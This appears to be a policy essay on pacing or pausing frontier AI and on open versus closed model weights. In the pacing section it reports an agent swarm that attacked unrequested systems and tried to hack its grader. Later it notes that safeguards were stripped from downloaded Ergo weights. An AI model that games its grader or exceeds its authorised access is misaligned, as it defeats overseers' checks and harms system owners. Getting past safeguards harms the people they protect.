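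On the omission test, the race frame leaves out the incident channel, human control of military decisions, Turobov's mutual recognition of rules, and plans to withstand whatever AI brings, such as Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy. A person can support all four and still want the United States to stay ahead. Bessent, for example, supports the first two and wants the United States to stay ahead.

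The race framing was most misleading in the argument that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. Opponents used this argument against SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models before releasing them. The argument holds only if testing would use up much of the American lead and the lost time would matter permanently. But a company could train its next model while testing the current one. China also has rules, and Graylin describes its AI industry as among the most heavily regulated in the world. There may have been good reasons to oppose SB 1047, but opponents who relied on the race argument needed to estimate how much delay the bill would cause.

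## What slowing AI down can mean

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

The letter asked for less than many people remember. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research and development, or on using systems already on the market. A company that complied could have kept looking for better algorithms, training smaller models and selling access to GPT-4. But Aguirre describes the later debate as being about "whether we should temporarily halt giant AI experiments". That yes-or-no question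 leaves out what companies may do during the halt and what would end it.

In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a pause made little sense because he did not see how developers would use the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought models provided plenty of evidence about what can go wrong, and he wanted to slow down.

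### How "pacing" entered the debate

Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. They wrote that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results, so society may need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The tools to slow the whole frontier do not yet exist, and the signatories wanted the US government to help develop them.

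AI staff asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, but some news reports said they had asked for the slowdown itself. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026), a CNN story, reported that the staff had urged the government to slow development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described the request correctly.

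Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the model repository Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

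His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing does not mean halting training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and pace the frontier. The essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered on 30 November, also announced several voluntary measures. For example, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for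 research to make future models more capable.

### Questions that separate the proposals

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has published some of the most detailed proposals for pacing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) lists the group's four questions about any such proposal: whether the slowdown is conditional, what safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it restricts, and what someone must verify to enforce it.

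A slowdown can be unconditional, such as a cap of 10 per cent on the compute that companies may use for AI research, whatever happens. It can also be conditional, such as a rule that stops a company only when its model fails a risk assessment. A conditional rule might stop one company and not its rival, or stop a company one week and not the next. A safeguard is a specific measure that makes development safer, such as having models reason in readable text instead of strings of numbers that people cannot follow. Inputs include compute and the labour of people and AI systems.

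Lifland argues that even a rule about safeguards needs restrictions on inputs, because a company that has not met the requirements must be made to stop something. Nearly every rule also requires checks on compute, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on computers the auditors don't know about.

The Project therefore wants companies to begin by disclosing how they use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company first logs every job it runs, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. The company then sorts the jobs by whether they make AI more capable and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor checks them. In an invented example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for other research,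 and the rest is idle or used to screen for misuse.

Sorting the jobs is the hard part, because much safety research also makes models more useful. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring each company to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety and publish nearly all the code and results from that work. The company would then have little reason to use that share for secret improvements to its models. Hidden computers are a separate problem. According to the full version of the compute proposal on Dean and Larsen's website, its basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

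### What each measure would gain

The table shows how much delay each of four measures would cause, according to the Project's own model of AI progress. The first three estimates come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last comes from Larsen and Dean. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research and progress accelerates.

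| Measure | What it restricts | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | The start of one large training run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait after each new model, throughout takeoff | Use of the newest model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait after each new model | Use of the newest model for AI research | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months, to the same two milestones |
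| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | Compute for capabilities research | About a year before the intelligence explosion |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues in the meantime. Staff keep running experiments and finding better algorithms, which the delayed training run can then use. The model Anthropic starts training in January should therefore be better than the one it would have started in November, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland calls such unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could cause a sudden burst of progress once training resumes, or that China could steal them.

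A waiting period instead takes away the newest research assistant. The company continues with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. If better models double the speed of research every D months, and a company has to use models that are L months old, its research runs at a share S of full speed, where

S = 2^(−L/D)

When D is six months, research runs at about 95 per cent of full speed with a 14-day wait and 79 per cent with a two-month wait. If progress accelerates until D is one month, the two-month wait reduces research to 25 per cent of full speed. This simple formula ignores that slower research also lengthens D, but it may explain why the modelled delay keeps growing between full automation of AI research and the later milestone.

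A cap on compute immediately reduces the number of experiments, the number of AI researchers at work and the size of training runs. If takeoff would last 8 months at full speed, a cap that cut the speed to 40 per cent would stretch it to 20 months, a gain of a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how a lasting reduction in speed can gain far more time than a single interruption.

If the cap is a percentage of a company's total compute, it loosens as that total grows. The Project assumes in its model that compute grows by about 180 per cent a year. A company that cuts capabilities research from 64 per cent of its compute to 15 per cent reduces the compute for that research by a factor of 4.3, but after about 17 months of such growth it would be using as much as before the cap. A limit set as a share of the company's 2026 compute would not loosen.

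*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), also from the Project, judges caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Caps slow research immediately, and waiting periods do more in the long run, so the best policy would combine them.

Waiting periods can also differ. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that a rule must specify how long the wait lasts, what it blocks and when it begins. Under her proposal, a company sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and for a fixed number of days afterwards may use the model internally only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90. It would not block further training, partly because blocking it would build up an overhang and partly because doing so would encourage companies to submit fewer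 versions for testing.

### How far to trust these figures

All the delays in the table come from one group's model, and Lifland says the waiting-period figures are medians of wide ranges. The 60–90 day estimate generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) runs the same model as far as superintelligence. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. This confirms that the model produces small delays, but it is not independent evidence that real delays would be small. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not gain that much time.

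The forecasts also depend heavily on one assumption about research skill. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the Project's model by assuming that AI improves only slowly at judging whether an experimental result will matter in the real world. This assumption moved the forecast date at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month difference that is larger than any delay in the table.

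Researchers also disagree about how much limits on compute would slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of that length. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in two recent models and doubts that caps alone would slow such innovation much. If so, a cap might delay progress by less than a year. But many of these improvements came from human researchers, and AIs that do research need compute to run as well as for experiments.

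The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the numbers, because it follows from whether research continues at full speed. The 2–3 day figure leaves out some of what Anthropic did. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that the pause sets Anthropic back substantially against its competitors, even if it hardly delays dangerous AI.

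### Stopping only when a safety case fails

The conditional proposal with the most support would require companies to make a safety case for each model, which is an argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If independent auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it answered their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) accepts that risk assessment matters but opposes relying on this rule.

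Westover imagines a box that infallibly detects whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even with such a box, he argues, it would be a mistake to stop only when it gave a warning. Thieves could steal the algorithms of a company that had not yet built anything dangerous. A company that waits until it is close to danger might also be unable to stop in time, just as a driver heading for a cliff might find the brakes weaker than expected. And a promise to stop later does little to persuade rivals, who more readily believe a company that is already giving something up.

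According to Westover, nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under pressure to let progress continue, so they would probably approve dangerous models. Companies could then carry on as before, with official approval.

The case for tying the pace of AI development to risk is that a slowdown is supposed to reduce risk. In August, Lifland and his colleagues described an enforced risk limit as probably the ideal regime, though hard to carry out well. A limit of, say, 1 per cent existential risk a month might force a company to choose a safer but less efficient algorithm, which it would gain nothing by doing under a compute cap. The limit would also allow rapid progress when the evidence of safety was strong, which would give people better AI tools for safety research. Evan Hubinger's proposal,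 discussed in the Project's comparison of caps and waiting periods, would use risk assessments to decide when a company may start using a new model internally. He prefers this to reallocating compute.

Westover's objection about loose judgement is strong, but it partly applies to his own proposals. Whoever sets a cap at 10 per cent instead of 30, or a wait at six months instead of two, must also judge how dangerous AI is. A cap at least requires that judgement only once, and auditors can check whether a company has kept to it more easily than they can check whether its model is safe. Westover also concedes that a safety-case rule might stop companies for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and could let an adversary get ahead. His main worry is the opposite, that auditors would approve too much, and which risk is greater depends on who the auditors answer to.

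The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Westover wants caps and waiting periods as stopgaps while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. A supporter of safety cases could accept those stopgaps too, and disagree only about when the science will be good enough to replace them.

### Whom the limits cover and who decides

A measure can have a very different effect when one company adopts it alone than when every company does. If only Anthropic waits 14 days, its rivals may use the time to catch up. If all American companies wait, they keep their positions relative to one another but may lose ground to China. The Project expects American companies to recover some of that loss, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have weaker ones to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about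 nine times as much AI compute as China, not a lead of a few months in research, and that slowing research doesn't give up this advantage. The argument depends on export controls holding, among other things.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei should not be the one to set the limits. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks that all of Anthropic's proposals would benefit the company and that it could revise them when they became inconvenient.

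Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can fine them heavily. Evaluators without that backing, working beside much better-paid employees, would be tempted to apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

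The November essay partly answers this objection. It proposes legally requiring embedded evaluators at all frontier companies and giving the government power to block dangerous training as well as releases. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that federal rules should mostly leave states free to go further and that complying with federal rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. These proposals would give outsiders more power over Anthropic, though its chief executive still drafted them. The Project supports letting the government block models despite "many huge problems", because it trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. The White House Accord's commitments to outside auditing remain voluntary, so Karpf's objection still applies to existing arrangements.

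### How much time is enough

Much of the disagreement about whether to slow down or stop depends on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He thinks the risks can be made very small if people make the right choices, in which case a year or two of slower progress might be enough.

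Lifland thinks many years are needed, far longer than the American lead over China, so a purely domestic slowdown could not be enough. The Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Calling this conditional plan "pro-pause" leaves out most of it, including what the United States would do if negotiations failed.

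The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has proposed one of the agreements that the Project would consider. Under this proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, prohibit research towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to detect cheating. People could keep using existing AI systems. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

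To argue for stopping, Olle Häggström uses the image of a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had compared Amodei's September essay to a proposal to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver needs to stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he says that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would delay progress by only 12 weeks, even if no useful research happened during the waits.

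The image is persuasive only if the car can stop somewhere safe. Carlsmith argues mainly for "building the brakes", so that people can stop if the evidence gets worse. He thinks opponents who admit that some scenarios require restraint are in effect planning for humanity to die in those scenarios. But he also says restraint could do harm by concentrating power, giving up ground to authoritarian states, or provoking a backlash without making anyone safer.

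Carlsmith distinguishes between "red-lighting", which halts progress, and "green-lighting", which lets it continue once developers have shown that the next step is safe. An international body that only halted progress would need to detect forbidden work. One that also approved new models would need to examine them, which might mean sharing valuable secrets among countries that distrust one another. A treaty could postpone these examinations, but only while the halt holds. As algorithms improve, computers outside the treaty's control become more dangerous, and research on algorithms is harder to monitor than large data centres.

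Anton Leicht reaches a different view from Häggström partly because he worries about a different problem. His underlying concern in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) is that AI is developing faster than institutions can respond, for example when passing a law takes longer than building a new generation of models. He thinks it would be a "blunder" to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He would rather prepare limits on inputs, safety standards that models must meet, and speed limits, and use them in sequence. Limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on, but seem fairly easy to evade.

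Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone can want strict safety standards but not slower progress, or oppose most safety rules and still want slower progress so that society can adapt without those rules. He suggests that pacing could even appeal to accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, because a sudden crisis might lead the government to take control of the industry.

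### When a delay is worth having

In a 2026 paper, Nick Bostrom considers when it would be best for people alive today to launch superintelligence. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now living will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

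A much simpler calculation shows how such a trade-off works. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths and that a failed one would kill everybody. Let p be the chance of failure if people launch it now, m the share of people who die each year, and Δ the amount by which a year of safety work would reduce p. Waiting a year saves more of the people now alive if

Δ > m(1 − p) / (1 − m)

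About 0.8 per cent of people die each year. If p is 20 per cent, the right-hand side is about 0.65 percentage points. Waiting a year is well worth it if safety research reduces the risk by 5 points in that time, but not if it reduces it by only half a point. Someone who also cares about future generations will wait longer, because a catastrophe would prevent all of them from existing, while a one-year delay would do them comparatively little harm.

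The formula depends on what people do with the year, so Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 applies here too. It also holds only if waiting does no harm of its own. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. For example, it might come too early and discredit a later one, exempt military projects, require oppressive enforcement, or become a permanent ban. A supporter could fairly reply that several of these describe a badly designed pause, but anyone deciding whether to back a pause has to consider the versions governments would actually adopt.

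An early pause could leave less time for safety work later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when the most critical period will come, and that pausing and resuming before it might shorten it. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, restricting training compute speeds up later progress only if two things happen: the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. A limit that rises gradually avoids the first condition. The first essay therefore recommends adjustable brakes. Its detailed proposal combines a hard cap on research compute, a tax that rises with use below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs.

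### Where the pause axis gives the wrong order

An axis from "no pause" to "pause" should at least rank policies by how much they delay dangerous AI, but it doesn't. Anthropic stopped pretraining for six weeks, which delays dangerous AI by only 2 or 3 days in the Project's model. A 15 per cent cap wouldn't require any company to stop training, yet in the same model it causes a delay of about a year. Policies that leave training running can therefore differ from each other by more than a six-week pause differs from no pause, so the axis fails the spread test. If the model is even roughly right, the label misled anyone who assumed that a six-week pause would delay dangerous AI by six weeks.

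The word "pause" also fails the bundling test, because a company can stop training, stop research or stop releasing models without doing the others. Safety and speed can vary separately too, although people often assume that more safety requires slower progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute early from customers to safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower, without delaying any new capability. This does almost as well as the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research, though the percentages depend on how the model is calibrated. Larsen and Dean would instead move compute to customers, raising the share that serves them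 from 19 to 51 per cent in their example, because they want to slow capabilities research.

Whether slowing down helps depends on who slows down, how they use the time and whether progress catches up afterwards. The axis therefore fails the sign test for a pause by a single company or a short pause that comes too early. It does better on that test for a long international slowdown that includes safety research, though even that could concentrate power. The axis also fails the omission test because it leaves out building the tools requested in the July letter and disclosing how companies use their compute. Neither policy slows AI by itself, but both make most kinds of slowdown easier to enforce.

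The best argument for a plain pause is that people can check whether companies comply. Lifland and his colleagues list a temporary halt to improving frontier models as the simplest of their domestic options. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, so auditors would not have to decide which experiments counted as safety research. That is a good reason to keep a full pause available for an emergency, even for someone who would normally prefer a cap. But Lifland and his colleagues regard the halt as a stopgap. Replacing it would still mean answering questions about conditions, inputs and verification, which the choice between pausing and not pausing leaves out.

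## Open and closed AI models

AI companies have to decide who may use their models, and on what terms. Between late October and early December 2026, three companies each let anyone download the weights of a large new model: Mistral Large 4 from Mistral in France, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot in China, and Ergo from Amazon. Supporters of open models say that such releases spread power and invite scrutiny, while opponents say that they put dangerous tools beyond anyone's control. A model has many parts, and a company can release some and keep the rest, but both sides tend to treat openness as one property.

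### What a developer can release

In February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 scholars and practitioners to discuss what "open" should mean for AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) sets out the resulting framework, which divides a model into data, code and weights. Documentation, safeguards and licences can attach to any of these.

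| What the developer releases | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model, adapt it to new tasks and study its internal workings |
| Weights saved during training | Study how abilities develop as training goes on |
| Training data | Look for bias, hate speech or private information in what the model learned from |
| Training code | Retrain the model on other data and see how training choices affect it |
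| Test data and prompts | Repeat the developer's tests and find gaps in them |
| Documentation | Learn what the model is meant for and where it tends to fail |
| A permissive licence | Use, change and share the released parts legally |

Some components of an AI model are of little use alone. A researcher with only the weights can show that a model treats one group of people unfairly, but may be unable to trace the problem to the training data. Someone with the data and code but no computing power cannot retrain a large model.

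Basdevant and colleagues also distinguish a model from the system around it. A company that runs a chatbot can filter its answers and log how people use it. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without doing either. Safety therefore depends partly on who runs a model, not only on its weights.

### From source code to a matrix

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, trace the choice between "open" and "closed" to the history of software. Copyright gives a program's author exclusive control by default, so companies could sell runnable programs while hiding the human-readable source code. In the 1980s Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project, argued that users had a right to run, study, change and share software. Supporters adopted the name "open source" in the late 1990s, partly to appeal to businesses.

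Copyleft open-source licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same terms, while permissive ones usually require only credit. But these differences all concern the source code, and a programmer who has it can inspect, repair and rebuild the program. A single scale from closed to open therefore described software fairly well.

AI has no obvious counterpart to source code. People who want to change a model's behaviour usually adjust its weights, but the weights do not reveal what data the developer trained the model on. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the data or the model itself should count as the "source", and leave the question open.

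In 2023 the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman replaced the two poles with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. This was an improvement because it separated models that nobody outside the company can use from those that anyone can pay to use. But a gradient is still a single axis, so it has no place for a developer that publishes all its training data but only rents out the model. It also mixes different kinds of facts, since "staged" describes a schedule and "downloadable" describes what users receive. Mistral Large 4, for example, fits both levels because it was released in stages and is now downloadable.

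Other researchers gave models marks. A project at Radboud University judged them on 13 features, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index used 100 indicators. Adding up such marks brings back the single axis. If cᵢ is a model's mark for component i, and wᵢ is the importance that the scorer gives to that component, the total is

O = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ

The ranking of two models by openness can reverse when a scorer changes how much each component counts. A user who wants to run a model privately will value different components from a historian who wants to know what it was trained on. The ranking stays the same for every scorer only if one model is at least as open on every component and more open on at least one. Some pairs of models meet this condition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training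 code. If its licence is no stricter, that model is more open than one released as weights alone, however much each component counts.

Basdevant and colleagues, and later Nobel and colleagues, describe each component separately without adding up the results. Nobel and colleagues call their version a matrix and take the word "unbundling" from telecommunications, where regulators once made telephone companies rent parts of their networks to competitors but let them keep control of other parts. Similarly, a law could require AI companies to publish documentation but not weights. A matrix doesn't rank anything, so a legislator still has to decide which components matter for the purpose at hand.

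### Two open-weight models compared

Ergo and Mistral Large 4 are similar in size, with 1.1 trillion and 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Anyone can download either model, but neither is simply more open than the other.

| | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free to download | Free to download |
| When the weights came out | On the day of the announcement | About three weeks after a hosted preview began |
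| Public testing before then | None | Three weeks |
| Licence | Amazon's own | Mistral's own |

Amazon released Ergo's weights sooner, but Mistral gave outsiders a chance to find problems while it could still fix them. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the planned testers included cybersecurity leaders and government authorities as well as developers. Mistral says it used their feedback and three more weeks of training to improve the model before publishing the weights. Whether Mistral Large 4 is more open than Ergo depends on whether one cares more about getting a model quickly or about influencing it.

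Even a single component can be open to one user and closed to another. According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), the licence allows people to change Ergo, sell it and build it into commercial products. But a company that offers Ergo to others as a hosted service needs a separate contract with Amazon if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue in twelve months. A small start-up can therefore host Ergo without the contract that a large cloud company would need. The licence also forbids all users from reconstructing the training data.

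### The case for a yes-or-no definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects the idea that openness comes in degrees. Its essay *There are no “Degrees of Open”* argues that a user either has the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system or does not. A licence that forbids some uses restricts that freedom, so the OSI would not call a model "80% open" even if its other terms were generous. Projects can still differ in how they are run and what they are for. The database SQLite has few contributors and the cloud software Kubernetes has a global foundation behind it, but both give users the same freedoms.

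By this standard Ergo is not open source, because its licence restricts hosting and some uses. In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none met the standard either, because none came with the information about training data that the OSI asks for.

The definition helps anyone who has to act on the label "open source." Programmers can build on open-source software without asking permission or hiring a lawyer. A government that wants to give open-source developers lighter legal obligations needs a test that officials can apply. A yes-or-no rule also makes it harder for companies to claim the reputation of open source while keeping control. The OSI fears a repeat of the period when large cloud platforms turned open-source projects into proprietary services and gave little back.

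The definition is much less helpful for judging danger. It puts Ergo in the same category as a model that never leaves its developer's servers, because neither grants all the freedoms. Yet only Ergo can be copied by a criminal, who won't be deterred by its licence. Legal restrictions, like legal freedoms, can also give people control. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. That restriction might fail the OSI's test, but it protects communities that could have no say under an unrestricted release.

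### Whether open models spread power

The best-known argument against equating openness with distributed power is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that even the most open AI does not by itself reduce the power of large companies, because a few of them control the computing power, data and development tools that others need. Openness can even strengthen those companies, because when outsiders improve software that works best with their products, they benefit from work they did not pay for.

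Ergo fits this argument well. Cornelißen reports that the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four Nvidia GB300 or eight B200 data-centre chips. Amazon rents out the model for $3 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). Suppose hiring eight suitable chips costs $40 an hour, an invented figure. Ignoring Amazon's charge for input, a business would have to generate about 13 million tokens an hour, or 3,700 a second, before hiring the chips became cheaper, and few small businesses could keep a server that busy.

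Amazon also has a speed advantage that customers do not get with the weights. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's standard service and 2,200 in a "Turbo" mode that uses Amazon's own chips. The licence allows customers to leave Amazon's service, but they may lose some speed. The large cloud companies best able to offer an alternative need Amazon's agreement to host the model.

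Still, open weights take some power away from the leading AI companies. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, according to Mozilla. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Several hosts can sell the same open model and compete on price. A customer who has downloaded a model can also keep using it if its developer raises prices or goes out of business.

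Mozilla's survey also suggests that compute is only part of the difficulty. High infrastructure or compute costs were the problem developers named most often, but only 27 per cent of 1,411 named them. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to the tools for running open models. Better tools would help with that but would not help a small company train a new frontier model, so open weights spread the ability to use and sell AI much more than the ability to build it. This should encourage people worried about high prices more than people worried about who controls the most capable systems, which is the concern about a single AGI project.

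### Whether closed models are safe

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, fix faults and withdraw a model. These advantages depend on the weights staying private and on the company using its control well.

Weights can be stolen or leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Other companies' weights may be little safer, given the weak security that Belfield described. A stolen model may be worse than a published one in one respect, because defenders may not know that anyone has it.

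A rival can also copy much of what a closed model does without access to its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. The copy is imperfect, and it most easily learns what the original's answers show, so a model that refuses dangerous requests gives away less about them. But any company that sells answers to the public also gives rivals material to train on, and Anthropic has reported that some competitors used fraudulent accounts to collect it.

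Closing a model's weights does not necessarily keep others from matching its capabilities. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1, which was closed, and DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model. *Unbundling AI Openness*, which otherwise warns against the open-or-closed frame, gives R1 as an example of how adversaries can use openness to save years and billions of dollars. The example does not show that the United States could have prevented R1 by restricting open weights. DeepSeek probably did benefit from published research and open software. That might be a reason to restrict papers and code, but not weights, because these are different components with different benefits. Keeping o1's weights closed still gained OpenAI some time, because DeepSeek could have used o1 immediately if OpenAI had published them.

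Developers can stage a release to try to keep the advantages of private weights for a while. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, so it had 12 days in which it could still have withdrawn the model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company also cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Cutting the data probably protects better than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals would still have to supply the missing knowledge.

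An open model's safeguards are easy to remove once its weights are published. Mistral reports that Large 4, as released, refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured for any open model. The day after Amazon published the weights of Ergo, Cornelißen found versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed. Using these versions breaks the licence, but Amazon cannot take back copies that people already have.

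### How far behind open-weight models are

The danger of releasing a model depends partly on whether people can already get something as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, up from 64 when its weights were released. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind, up from 175 at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release. The true lags are probably longer, because AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

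The three-month gap is an average over many skills, and its size varies greatly by skill. When Amazon released Ergo's weights, it compared the model with others on a range of tests (Amazon, 2026).

| Test | Best open-weight score | Best closed score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 63.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65.2 (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
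| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's own "Ultra Long Horizon" test | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

An open-weight model leads on the first of these tests, but the best closed model scores more than three times as high on the last. Scores also depend on who runs the test. Amazon reports a score of 30.1 for Mistral Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mistral reports 41.

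The lag was longer for hacking, the skill that most worries many opponents of open weights. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

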